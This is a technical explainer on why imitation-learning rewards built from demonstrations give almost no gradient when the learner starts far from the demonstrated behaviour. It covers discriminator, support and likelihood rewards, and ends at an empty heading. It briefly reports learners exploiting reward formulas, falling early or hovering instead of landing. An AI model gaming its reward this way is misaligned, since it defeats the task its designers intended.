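# Imitation rewards that give no learning signal when the learner starts far from the demonstrations

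## Background: turning demonstrations into a reward

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as approximating an expert's behaviour from data about that behaviour, where the expert can be a person, a hand-written planning program or another trained model. The expert is the demonstrator, and the program being trained is the learner. One way to imitate is to score how closely the learner's behaviour resembles the demonstrations, then train the learner by trial and error to raise that score. But if nothing the learner does at the start of training resembles the demonstrations, every attempt may get the same score, and the learner then can't tell which attempts were better.

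### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score. A simulated two-legged robot, for example, is in some state at each moment (the angles and speeds of its joints, the height and tilt of its body) and takes an action (a set of torques at the joints). Physics determines the next state. Training changes the policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. After each action the learner receives a reward, a single number. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

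The goal is a policy with the highest expected return. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) stress in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that the learner never receives the correct action, only a number for the action it took, so it has to find good behaviour by chance before it can repeat it. Many algorithms follow a policy gradient. They sample attempts, compare the returns, and change the policy to make the better-than-average attempts more probable.

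The same terms apply to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), the policy is the model, and a trajectory is a complete answer. Often the only reward comes at the end, for the whole answer.

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. A policy therefore affects which states the learner reaches as well as what it does in them. A policy's state-action distribution is how often each state-action pair occurs over many runs. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses a discounted version, the occupancy measure, in which a visit at step t has weight γᵗ. The paper relies on a known theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy,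 which can be recovered by dividing the weight of each pair by the total weight of its state to get the probability of the action. Matching the demonstrator's distribution of pairs is therefore equivalent to matching the demonstrator's policy, and most of the rewards described below are attempts to do that.

### Copying the actions

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which involves no reward. It uses supervised training to predict the demonstrator's action from the demonstrator's state. For language models, this is usually called supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to predict each token of an expert answer from the prompt and the expert's earlier tokens.

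Cloning trains the learner on states the demonstrator visited, but in use the learner visits states that its own actions lead to. A small mistake takes it to a state slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next prediction is a little worse, which takes it further away. This problem is called compounding errors, and the mismatch between the two sets of states is called covariate shift. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A clone that errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes, on average, over T steps of its own. With an error rate of one in a thousand and runs of 100 steps, the bound allows 10 mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

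How bad this is in practice depends heavily on the setting. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language models ordinarily train on, can keep error from growing with the length of the task. The proof requires that the total reward stay within a fixed range and that the class of policies not be too rich. Cloning is harder for robots, because their actions are continuous and a learner can approximate them but never match them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in use than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though disturbances in those systems die out quickly by themselves.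 More complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth, and so can cloning from demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, involves running the learner, asking the demonstrator for the right action in every state the learner reached, and adding those actions to the training data. This requires a demonstrator who is available to label new states, and often only recordings are available.

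### Building a reward and letting the learner practise

The alternative is to turn the recording into a reward and let the learner practise to earn it. A demonstration reward is any reward based on demonstrations rather than success at the task. The older name for the wider project is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is best.

Scarce data is perhaps the most common of the three main reasons people choose this route. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) observe that cloning and reward-based methods would both recover the demonstrator exactly if optimisation were perfect, but that reward-based methods do much better with only a handful of trajectories. Based on their experiments, they attribute most of the difference to matching the demonstrator's states. Cloning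 teaches the learner what to do in the demonstrated states but doesn't train it to return to them after it leaves, whereas a reward for being in those states does.

Recordings may also lack actions. A video of a person walking shows positions but not joint torques, and a robot with a different body could not execute the person's actions anyway. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the word "observations" only for data that contains states without actions. Cloning needs actions to predict, so someone must first infer the missing ones, but a reward can be computed from states alone.

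The remaining reason is robustness to the learner's own mistakes. During practice, the learner receives scores in the states its errors lead to. Ho and Ermon write that compounding error is not an issue for inverse reinforcement learning, because the reward ranks whole trajectories instead of fitting single steps. This holds only for methods that practise. Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound also covers inverse reinforcement learning that has no further contact with the environment, so the protection comes from the practice and not from the reward itself. A reward can also carry over to new situations. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a clone that has learned to turn right at a particular junction has no basis for choosing a turn at a junction the demonstrator never visited, while a reward might capture the demonstrator's preference for fast roads with few stop signs.

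Learning from a reward requires an environment to practise in, many attempts, and a reward that is informative. A reward can agree with the demonstrations without being informative. Gammelli and colleagues point to the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere. It is consistent with any set of demonstrations because it makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's, and for the same reason it is useless for learning.

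### Support and overlap

Suppose the demonstrations show the two-legged robot walking steadily, and the untrained learner falls over at once. The demonstrations occupy a small region of the space of possible state-action pairs, where the body is upright and the legs alternate. Each of the learner's attempts begins at the edge of this region, since the robot starts on its feet, and then moves to a distant region where the body lies on the ground. If the robot falls after 20 steps of a 1,000-step run, at most 2 per cent of the learner's state-action pairs lie in the demonstrated region. The share is probably smaller, because even while the robot is upright, its random torques differ from those used in walking.

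The island is the support of the demonstrator's distribution, meaning the set of situations and actions with nonzero probability under it. Overlap is how much of the learner's behaviour falls where that distribution has appreciable probability.

The word "appreciable" is needed because support alone is too broad a notion for many demonstrators. When a language model samples its words, it normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so its support contains every possible text, including gibberish. Two such models have the same support but may still have practically no overlap. Finite recordings have the opposite problem, because they can cover too little of the support. Ho and Ermon note that in a large environment most pairs never occur in the recordings, including pairs that the demonstrator would sometimes produce. Estimating the support from data therefore requires deciding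 how far it extends beyond the recorded pairs.

### The families of demonstration reward

A support-based reward is high inside the estimated support of the demonstrations and low outside it. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto et al., 2019) starts with a binary reward of 1 inside the support and 0 outside, then replaces it with a graded score because a learner with continuous actions would almost never receive a reward of 1.

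The other families are similarity-based: they score how closely behaviour resembles the demonstrations.

- A discriminator is a classifier that separates the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and the reward rises with D, the probability it gives that a sample is the demonstrator's. (Some papers define D the other way round.) Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, apply this to language models, with a small classifier that compares expert answers and the model's own answers on eight features, such as helpfulness and length, and a reward of log D.
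- A likelihood reward is the log-probability of the learner's behaviour under a model of the demonstrator, and a density-ratio reward compares that with its probability under the learner. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) has a language-model relative of these, a token-by-token reward from a fine-tuned model's log-probabilities measured against an earlier checkpoint of the same model.
- A distance reward falls as the learner's states and actions get further from the demonstrated ones. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
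- A text-overlap reward counts the words, or runs of words, that an answer shares with a reference answer. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) also starts from nothing but reference answers, but learns a continuous reward from them in place of counting words.

These families are related. If p is the demonstrator's density at some state-action pair and q is the learner's, then the output D of an ideal discriminator satisfies log D − log(1 − D) = log(p/q), as Ghasemipour and colleagues show. A discriminator can therefore estimate the density ratio p/q without modelling either density.

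### The Kullback-Leibler divergence

Many of these rewards amount to reducing a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is not symmetric, so there are two of them:

Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p)

The sums are over all state-action pairs, with integrals replacing them for continuous quantities. Both divergences are zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The forward divergence is an average over the demonstrator's state-action pairs, and the reverse divergence is an average over the learner's.

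Suppose a demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A learner that always goes left has a reverse KL of log 2, about 0.69, but its forward KL is infinite because it gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does. Another learner goes left, right and straight into the obstacle with probability one third each. Its forward KL is only log 1.5, about 0.41, but its reverse KL is infinite because the demonstrator never hits the obstacle. Forward KL is called "mode-covering" because it favours learners that cover everything the demonstrator does, even if they also do other things. Reverse KL favours learners that do only things the demonstrator does, even if they leave some out, and is called "mode-seeking". When the learner and demonstrator distributions have no shared support, both divergences are infinite.

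Behaviour cloning minimises a forward KL between the demonstrator's and learner's action probabilities, averaged over the demonstrator's states. Minimising the reverse KL leads to reinforcement learning. Freund, Sarafian and Kraus (2023) show in *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* that minimising KL(q‖p), where q is the learner's distribution and p is the demonstrator's, is the same as reinforcement learning with log(p/q) as the reward. The average is over the learner's own states, which *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) notes helps against covariate shift. The reward is therefore evaluated only in states the learner visits, and because it depends on q, it changes whenever the learner's distribution does.

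Language-model training also uses the KL divergence as a penalty to keep the learner from drifting far from where it began. Wiliński and colleagues, like many others, subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence from the learner to a reference model, a fixed model that is usually the learner's starting point.

### The problem and the decisions it raises

A policy gradient works on differences between the learner's own attempts. A demonstration reward, though, mostly has to separate the demonstrator from the learner, and it can do that perfectly while giving all the learner's attempts the same score. The robot that falls forwards and the robot that staggers for two steps before falling are both plainly not walking. If both score zero, nothing in the reward favours the stagger, although the stagger is the way towards walking. The demonstrations may be excellent and the reward may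 peak in exactly the right place, and training still goes nowhere, because the learner starts where the reward is flat. Someone who trains on a demonstration reward therefore has a series of decisions to make, roughly in this order:

- Work out why the reward is flat, since different causes call for different repairs.
- Choose what to measure during training, so that a missing signal shows up before the computing budget is gone.
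- Decide whether to use a warm start, that is, to begin from a model already trained on demonstrations or related data.
- Decide whether to follow a curriculum, an order of starting points, tasks or rewards from easy to hard. The robot might begin in mid-stride, for example.
- Decide whether to add a further reward for getting closer to the demonstrations, which is known as shaping, and how to keep it from changing which policy is best.
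- Where the reward rests on densities, estimate the demonstrator's and the learner's separately or together.
- Keep the reward as it is, or exchange it for one that measures distance or that blurs both distributions with noise.
- Where learner and demonstrator are both language models, choose between one score for each whole answer and a teacher's score for every token.
- Where the demonstrator is a person, settle how to work with recordings that are few, uneven in quality and perhaps without actions.

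## Why the gradient disappears

Under the update formula, a learner cannot improve when all its attempts earn the same score, whether that score is low or high.

### From reward to update

Write y for one complete attempt, such as a run of the robot or an answer from a language model, q(y) for the probability that the learner makes that attempt, and r(y) for its reward. The expected reward is

V = Σ q(y) r(y)

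with the sum over every possible attempt. Training changes the learner's parameters, and these affect V only through q, so the gradient of V is Σ r(y) ∇q(y). (A reward that depends on the learner, such as a discriminator's, counts as fixed during each update.) Nobody can sum over every possible attempt. But ∇q equals q ∇log q, which turns the sum into an average over attempts that the learner itself makes:

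∇V = E( r(y) ∇log q(y) )

This is the policy gradient. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇log q(y) makes attempt y more probable, and the reward is the weight on that direction.

If every attempt gets the same reward c, the gradient becomes c Σ ∇q(y), which is c times the gradient of Σ q(y). Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so this gradient is zero.

When every action earns the same reward, the terms of the average gradient cancel. For example, suppose a learner goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. Its one parameter is a score for "left", which a softmax function converts into a probability. Raising the parameter increases the log-probability of left at a rate of 0.3 and decreases that of right at a rate of 0.7. If both directions earn 5, the average gradient is 0.7 × 5 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 5 × 0.7 = 0. If right earns 6 instead, the average gradient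 is −0.21, so the parameter falls and the learner goes right more often. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 1,000,005 and 1,000,006 would also give −0.21.

Since a constant has no effect on the average, one can subtract the expected reward from every reward:

∇V = E( (r(y) − V) ∇log q(y) )

Most implementations subtract the batch's average reward, or something close to it, from each reward. A batch contains a limited number of attempts, so the effects of a constant reward cancel only approximately, and without the subtraction a large constant reward would change the learner at random. Subtracting the average makes the update exactly zero when every reward in the batch is identical.

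Both formulas average over the learner's own attempts, so a reward peak that the learner never gets near contributes nothing to the update.

### How the spread of rewards limits the gradient

The second formula is a covariance between the reward and ∇log q. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so rewards that barely vary give a gradient that is close to zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved an explicit bound of this kind. For a prompt x and rewards between −1 and 1, their Theorem 1 is

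‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · J · SD(x)^(2/3)

The left-hand side is the length of the expected gradient for that prompt. L is the number of tokens in the answer. J measures the network's sensitivity as the most that a small change in the parameters can move its next-token scores, across all positions and partial answers. SD(x) is the reward standard deviation over the learner's own answers to x.

Because of the exponent, the bound shrinks more slowly than the standard deviation. A standard deviation a thousand times smaller makes the bound only a hundred times smaller. The bound is also loose enough to allow a gradient of 60J with answers of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.001, so it is more useful for showing how the gradient scales than for estimating its size. It guarantees a small gradient when the standard deviation is small, but the gradient may still not be useful when the standard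 deviation is large.

The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a prompt on which every answer scores −0.9 has as little gradient as one on which every answer scores 0.9, although the model still has almost everything to learn on the first. Razin and colleagues expect this to happen when training is meant to reverse something the model already does, or when the task requires text unlike what the model learned from. In both cases, the model may give appreciable probability only to answers that are about equally bad. They found many such prompts in three of the seven datasets they examined.

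Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, doesn't prevent the gradient from vanishing. PPO replaces the expected reward with a clipped version so that the policy can't move far in one iteration. Razin and colleagues proved that PPO's gradient differs from the ordinary one by an amount proportional to how far the policy has moved since the iteration began. That distance is zero at the start of each iteration, so PPO's gradient vanishes there whenever the ordinary one does.

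The other is Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update so that its size depends little on the size of the raw gradient. But Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so if rewards vary substantially for some prompts and barely at all for others, the second group still contributes almost nothing relative to the first. All the paper's experiments used Adam, and the prompts whose rewards barely varied still improved little.

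### Flat rewards and unreachable rewards

The spread can be small because the reward is nearly the same across the whole region where the learner is, or because better rewards exist but the learner almost never gets to them. A formula from Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, shows the difference. It applies to the simplest kind of softmax policy, which has a separate parameter θ(s, a) for each action a in each state s:

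∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the share of its time the learner spends in state s, with later steps discounted, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a there. The advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward the learner would get on average by taking action a once in state s and then acting as usual than by acting as usual from the start.

If the reward is flat, the advantage A is close to zero for everything the learner does, no matter how often it does it. If the reward is out of reach, A is large for some action in some state, but the learner visits that state so rarely (small d) or takes that action there so rarely (small π) that the product of the three is close to zero.

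If the right token has a probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while every other token earns 0, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to that token's parameter is about one millionth. In practice, the learner's estimate of this derivative is usually zero, because it has to sample the token to get any reward, and a thousand attempts have only a one in a thousand chance of including it. Even if one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 85 per cent of batches of 16 attempts contain no success.

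In supervised training on the same token, by contrast, the gradient gets stronger as the demonstrated token becomes less likely, because the average is over the demonstrator's tokens rather than the learner's. The derivative of −log π(a) with respect to the token's own parameter is −(1 − π(a)), which is almost exactly −1 when the probability is one in a million. Razin and colleagues make the same contrast more generally, noting that the gradient of supervised fine-tuning need not vanish unless the loss is near its minimum.

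A policy that always does the same thing also has no spread in its rewards, whatever the reward function. Agarwal and colleagues point out that any nearly deterministic softmax policy has gradients close to zero. Razin and colleagues treat this as a special case of their theorem and think it is unlikely to matter for language models, which rarely put nearly all their probability on one answer.

Agarwal and colleagues analysed a clear example of how hard a distant reward can be to reach. The learner starts at one end of a chain of H + 2 states, and the only reward, 1 per step, is at the far end. Each state along the way offers four actions, of which one leads forward and the others lead back. The learner's policy is stochastic and chooses the forward action with probability just under one quarter in every state. It therefore steps back about three times as often as it steps forward, which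 makes each further state about three times harder to reach than the last.

Their Proposition 4.1 shows that the gradient and the higher derivatives, up to order H/(40 log 2H) − 1, are then at most (1/3)^(H/4) in size. Since the gradient is the derivative of order 1, the proposition covers it only for H above about 560. At H = 600 the bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁷², which would round to zero in the 32-bit numbers common in neural-network training, yet the learner's expected return is still at least 75 below the best possible. Some optimisation methods use curvature to escape flat spots, but here the curvature is tiny too.

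The result holds for exact gradients, so even perfect estimates would hardly help. With sampled attempts, the estimate would be zero because the learner would never see the reward. The result applies to methods that follow the policy gradient from a single starting state. Agarwal and colleagues note that methods designed for exploration, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. They also prove that a policy gradient reaches the best policy at a reasonable rate if the starting states cover the states that the best policy visits. Bhandari and Russo (2019) assume such a starting distribution for the same reason in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*.

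Most demonstration rewards are less sparse than the chain's, because the demonstrations also cover the early steps, where the learner can earn some reward. They are most like the chain's when a whole answer gets a single score, or when the demonstrations start in states the learner never reaches.

A reward can give no signal because it is flat around the learner or because the learner is unlikely to reach its better values, and these two causes can overlap. For example, a reward of 1 at the demonstrations and 0 everywhere else is flat around the learner, but the learner also has only a minute chance of reaching the 1. The distinction is still useful for deciding what to change. One can often replace a flat reward with another function of the same demonstrations that varies near the learner. If the reward already varies but reaching its better values takes a long series of unlikely steps,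 it makes more sense to change where the learner starts or what it can already do.

### Support-based rewards

Random Expert Distillation, the support-based method from the previous section, uses two neural networks to judge whether a state-action pair belongs to the demonstrations. Both take the pair as input and output a list of numbers. The first, the target network, has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's outputs, but only on demonstrated pairs. Let L be the squared difference between the two outputs. On pairs like the demonstrated ones L is small. On unfamiliar pairs the predictor has had no training, and L is usually larger. The reward is

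r = exp(−σL)

where σ is a constant that Wang and colleagues set so that most demonstrated pairs score close to 1.

This reward flattens very quickly as σL grows, though it never becomes exactly flat. It is 0.37 at σL = 1, 0.0067 at σL = 5, and 0.000000002 at σL = 20. If the learner finds an action that reduces L by a tenth, the reward rises by about 0.04 when σL starts at 1, but by only about 0.00000001 when it starts at 20, roughly three million times less.

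The exponential reward was meant to avoid the flatness of a binary reward. Wang and colleagues observe that a binary reward would work if the actions were discrete and the demonstrator always chose the same one in each state, since random exploration would eventually try the right action in every state. With continuous actions it fails because every action but the right one is "considered equally bad", whereas the exponential reward gives partial credit for similar actions. This solves the problem when the learner's actions are close to the right ones, but for a learner at σL = 20 the exponential reward is hardly different from the binary one.

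L is also an unreliable measure of distance, because nothing in the predictor's training makes the error grow steadily as a pair gets further from the demonstrations. Taking the logarithm of the reward, −σL, would restore the differences that the exponential shrinks to almost nothing, but those differences might not point towards the demonstrations.

The reward can also be constant at its maximum. If the predictor learned to match the target everywhere, L would be zero and every pair would earn 1. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility and report that ordinary gradient-based training did not cause it. They also discuss a similar problem, which arises if the demonstrator is random enough to take every action sometimes, so that its support is the whole space. With unlimited data, the estimated reward would then be constant, though they reply that one could use behaviour cloning in that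 case.

They tested the method on five simulated robots, with four demonstration trajectories for each. Three of the robots learned from a random starting policy. The other two, HalfCheetah and Ant, had to start from a policy already trained on the demonstrations by behavioral cloning. GAIL, Ho and Ermon's discriminator-based method, could train both from a random policy. The authors suggest that GAIL's reward encourages exploration because it keeps changing during training, whereas theirs is fixed. A fixed reward that is nearly flat around a random policy would produce the same pattern, but the scores alone don't show that this was the cause.

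A follow-up method combines the two signals. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, multiply the support score by the output of a discriminator:

r = exp(−σL) · D

The support score is treated as a measure of how far to trust the discriminator. Far from the demonstrations, the discriminator has little data and may give high rewards to odd behaviour. Multiplying by a support score near zero removes those rewards. But this looks like the wrong way to combine the two factors for a learner that starts far away, because both lie between 0 and 1 and a tiny value of either one makes the reward tiny.

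In the paper's experiments, that did not prevent learning. The authors kept only every twentieth state-action pair of each demonstration, which left 200 pairs for most robots. On HalfCheetah the support score alone then failed completely, with a return of about zero, while the product reached 4,632, about the same as the discriminator alone. The support score had evidently not erased the discriminator's differences. On Ant the product scored 4,176, compared with 3,413 for the discriminator's output alone and 1,006 for the support score alone. (These are the best of five training runs for each method.)

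Adding the two signals did noticeably worse in the authors' preliminary tests. This is surprising because a sum stays informative as long as either part does, so it ought to be safer when one is flat. The main difficulty in these tasks was probably unreliable rewards rather than missing ones. Wang and colleagues do describe the missing-signal problem. When the learner is very different from the demonstrator, the discriminator separates them with high confidence, and the learner receives a "tiny and uninformative reward" that slows training considerably.

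### The perfect discriminator

The theory behind that remark comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network generates images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. GAIL uses the same scheme, with the learner in place of the generator and demonstrations in place of real images. People who trained GANs had noticed that the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator improved.

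Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explained this with two theorems. If the real and generated images lie in two regions that do not touch, a smooth discriminator exists that outputs exactly 1 on the real images and 0 on the generated ones, and is constant in the neighbourhood of each region. The regions may also cross, provided that both have fewer dimensions than the space around them and do not run along each other. For example, two curves in a plane can cross at a point, but that point is a negligible part of either curve, and a discriminator can be right everywhere else.

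A GAN's generator receives the slope of the discriminator D at each image it makes, while a policy gradient needs only the value of D at each attempt. But if D is 0 at every attempt, the rewards are all equal, so the policy gradient also provides no learning signal.

The measure of difference that these methods minimise also stops responding. In its original form, a GAN with an ideal discriminator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

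JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

If p and q never overlap, then m equals p/2 wherever p is positive, so p/m is 2 and the first KL term is log 2. The second term is log 2 for the same reason, so the divergence, which is their average, is also log 2, or about 0.69. Moving the learner closer to the demonstrator doesn't reduce the divergence until the two distributions begin to overlap.

Arjovsky and Bottou trained image generators for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze them, and trained a discriminator from scratch against each one. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100 per cent, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator whose images already looked good. As the discriminator improved, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude over 4,000 steps. Users of the method therefore have to choose between a poorly trained discriminator, whose rewards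 are inaccurate, and a well trained one, whose rewards hardly vary.

How far the theorems apply to imitation depends on the learner. A policy that adds random noise to its actions covers more of the space than a thin curve, so it may overlap with the demonstrator. But even if they overlap, a flexible discriminator network can nearly always separate a few hundred recorded pairs from the learner's pairs. In a simple test problem with 5 to 100 demonstrations, Wang and colleagues saw an oversized discriminator gradually overfit and give arbitrary rewards in some regions.

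### Two bell curves

An example with exact numbers shows how much depends on the formula that turns D into a reward. The demonstrator produces numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learner produces numbers from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The log density ratio at a point x is

log(p/q) = −x²/2 + (x − 10)²/2 = 50 − 10x

At x = 10, the middle of the learner's distribution, log(p/q) is −50, so the ideal discriminator outputs D = p/(p + q), or about 2 × 10⁻²².

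One common reward, −log(1 − D), is also about 2 × 10⁻²² for such a small D. A program that computes 1 − D directly will round it to 1 and return a reward of exactly zero. Between x = 8 and x = 12, where about 95 per cent of the learner's samples fall, the reward never exceeds 10⁻¹³. It becomes sizeable only around x = 5, where the two densities are equal, and the learner produces a number that low about once in 3.5 million samples.

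With log D as the reward, the reward near x = 10 is almost exactly 50 − 10x, which has a slope of −10. It is about −30 at x = 8, −50 at x = 10 and −70 at x = 12, and its standard deviation over the learner's samples is 10. The learner therefore gets an immediate signal that smaller values of x score better.

The expected gradient for the learner's mean is about −10 with log D and about −0.0000045 with −log(1 − D). Both point towards the demonstrator, but the second is about two million times smaller, and nearly all of it comes from rare samples around x = 5. A batch of 10,000 samples will usually contain none of them. Similarly, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two distributions is within a millionth of its maximum, log 2, while the reverse KL divergence is 50 and falls steadily as the learner's mean approaches 0.

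Using log D does not always solve the problem, because the slope of −10 depends on knowing both densities exactly and on both being positive everywhere. Suppose the demonstrator's numbers all lie between −1 and 1 and the learner's all lie between 9 and 11. The true density ratio is then 0 at every number the learner produces, and its logarithm is minus infinity at all of them. The discriminator's loss requires only that D be close to 0 between 9 and 11. A network can meet this requirement whether its output falls steadily as x increases or drops sharply at x = 5 and is level from there on. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image generation, describes the second shape as the usual result, with a steep boundary in the gap and an almost flat surface around the generated samples.

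Even with the two bell curves, training does little to push a learned discriminator toward the right slope. Its loss at x = 10 is 2 × 10⁻²² if it gives the correct log ratio of −50, and 2 × 10⁻⁹ if it gives −20, a difference far too small to affect training. The slope near the learner therefore depends on the network's design, starting weights and training time. A very simple discriminator, such as one whose log ratio is a straight line, will slope the right way because a line that separates the learner from the demonstrations must slope that way. A discriminator with a gradient penalty may also do so, because this extra loss term discourages steep changes and so spreads the drop over the whole gap.

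When the discriminator's slope is accidental, a log D reward can be worse than a flat one because the logarithm magnifies tiny errors. Outputs of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹² are both effectively zero, but their natural logarithms differ by almost 7. The rewards then vary widely for reasons unrelated to similarity to the demonstrator. Arjovsky and Bottou found the equivalent problem in GANs. With −log D as the generator's loss, the gradient grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the images visibly worse.

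Likelihood rewards have the same problem. The log-likelihood of x under the demonstrator's bell curve is −x²/2 plus a constant, so its slope at x = 10 is also −10. But a density model fitted to recordings may have any shape near 10, because the recordings contain no data there. Text-overlap rewards cannot fall below zero. If the reference answer is in French and the learner writes only in English, nearly every answer shares no words with the reference and scores zero, and taking the logarithm cannot distinguish between answers with the same score.

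### Choosing the reward formula

Researchers have proposed several formulas for turning a discriminator's output into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, make them easy to compare by writing them all as functions of the log density ratio, ℓ = log(p/q). The table gives each formula's value where the two densities are equal (ℓ = 0), where the learner is moderately far away (ℓ = −2), and in the middle of the learner's bell curve above (ℓ = −50).

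| Method | Reward | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 0.13 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| GAIL-heuristic | log D | −0.69 | −2.13 | −50 |
| AIRL | ℓ, or log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | −2 | −50 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ · exp(ℓ) | 0 | 0.27 | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| DAIL | ½ · D · (tanh ℓ + 1) | 0.25 | 0.002 | 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶ |

Only log D and ℓ keep a slope at −50, and both are negative there. In tasks that can end early, this rewards ending sooner. If every step gives a reward of −50, a robot that falls after 20 steps totals −1,000 and one that stays up for 1,000 steps totals −50,000, so the learner does best by falling as soon as possible. Chirra and colleagues found that both rewards did poorly on a set of miniature arcade games, and give this as the likely reason. On simulated robots, where every episode ran for a fixed 1,000 steps, ℓ did slightly better than GAIL's reward. Rewards that are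 always positive favor longer episodes instead. In a spacecraft-landing task with early endings switched off, Wang and colleagues found that a spacecraft trained with GAIL learned to hover at the landing site from some starting positions, collecting reward instead of landing.

The last row of the table is a formula that Chirra and colleagues found by automated search. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, repeatedly combined pairs of existing formulas into new ones. For each of 200 candidates, the researchers trained a learner on a miniature version of Space Invaders and measured the Wasserstein distance between its behaviour and the demonstrations. The winning formula's distance was 20 per cent lower than that of GAIL, the best existing formula. It also beat all four existing formulas on the other arcade games. On the simulated robots it had the best mean score, but its median was slightly below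 that of ℓ.

This formula is the worst in the table for a learner that starts far away, because it is practically zero for any ℓ below about −1.8. The authors think this is why it works. In their experiments, most of the learner's log ratios were between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that they associate with random behaviour. A reward near zero in that tail filters out noise and mainly reflects the differences between moderately good actions.

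But those log ratios came from discriminators that mostly trained with a gradient penalty, which keeps them from becoming very confident. Even nearly random behaviour had a log ratio of only about −2, where GAIL's reward is still 0.13 and varies enough to learn from. The benchmark therefore compares formulas where the signal has not disappeared, and its ranking may not hold at −50. The best formula probably changes as the learner improves. Chirra and colleagues note that theirs stays the same throughout training, and they suggest looking for formulas that adapt to the learner's current log ratios.

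## How to tell that the signal has vanished

Detecting a vanished signal takes little work because the evidence is in the learner's own scores. You can run two checks before training starts and a third during training.

### Sample the untrained learner

Researchers can check for a vanished signal by having the untrained learner attempt each task many times, scoring the attempts with the demonstration reward, and recording the mean and standard deviation for each task separately. Almost no spread in the scores is a warning sign if the mean is low, but if the mean is high, the learner can already do the task. Scoring some demonstrations not used to build the reward shows what counts as high.

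Razin and colleagues estimated the mean and standard deviation of the reward for each prompt from ten answers. For each of their seven datasets, they took the 10th percentile of the standard deviation across prompts, leaving out prompts with a mean reward above 0.9 because those had little left to gain. The lower this percentile was, the further reinforcement learning fell behind supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The gap might have arisen because good answers were harder to find by sampling in those datasets, so they also built small classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still made little progress on inputs whose reward had a small initial standard deviation, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward on them.

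Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the signal from a pass-or-fail reward has vanished. If the learner succeeds 1 per cent of the time, all ten attempts will fail about 90 per cent of the time, which looks the same as a success rate of zero. As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row suggest a success rate below 3/n, so ruling out 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts. The difference matters because more sampling helps a learner that succeeds 1 per cent of the time but not one that never succeeds.

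If attempts vary in length, the total reward can vary even when the signal has vanished. With a constant reward of 0.69 per step, a robot that falls after 20 steps totals about 14 and one that falls after 40 totals about 28, though the reward contains no information about the demonstrations. Recording the reward per step as well as the total shows whether the reward is constant.

### Score a ladder of behaviours

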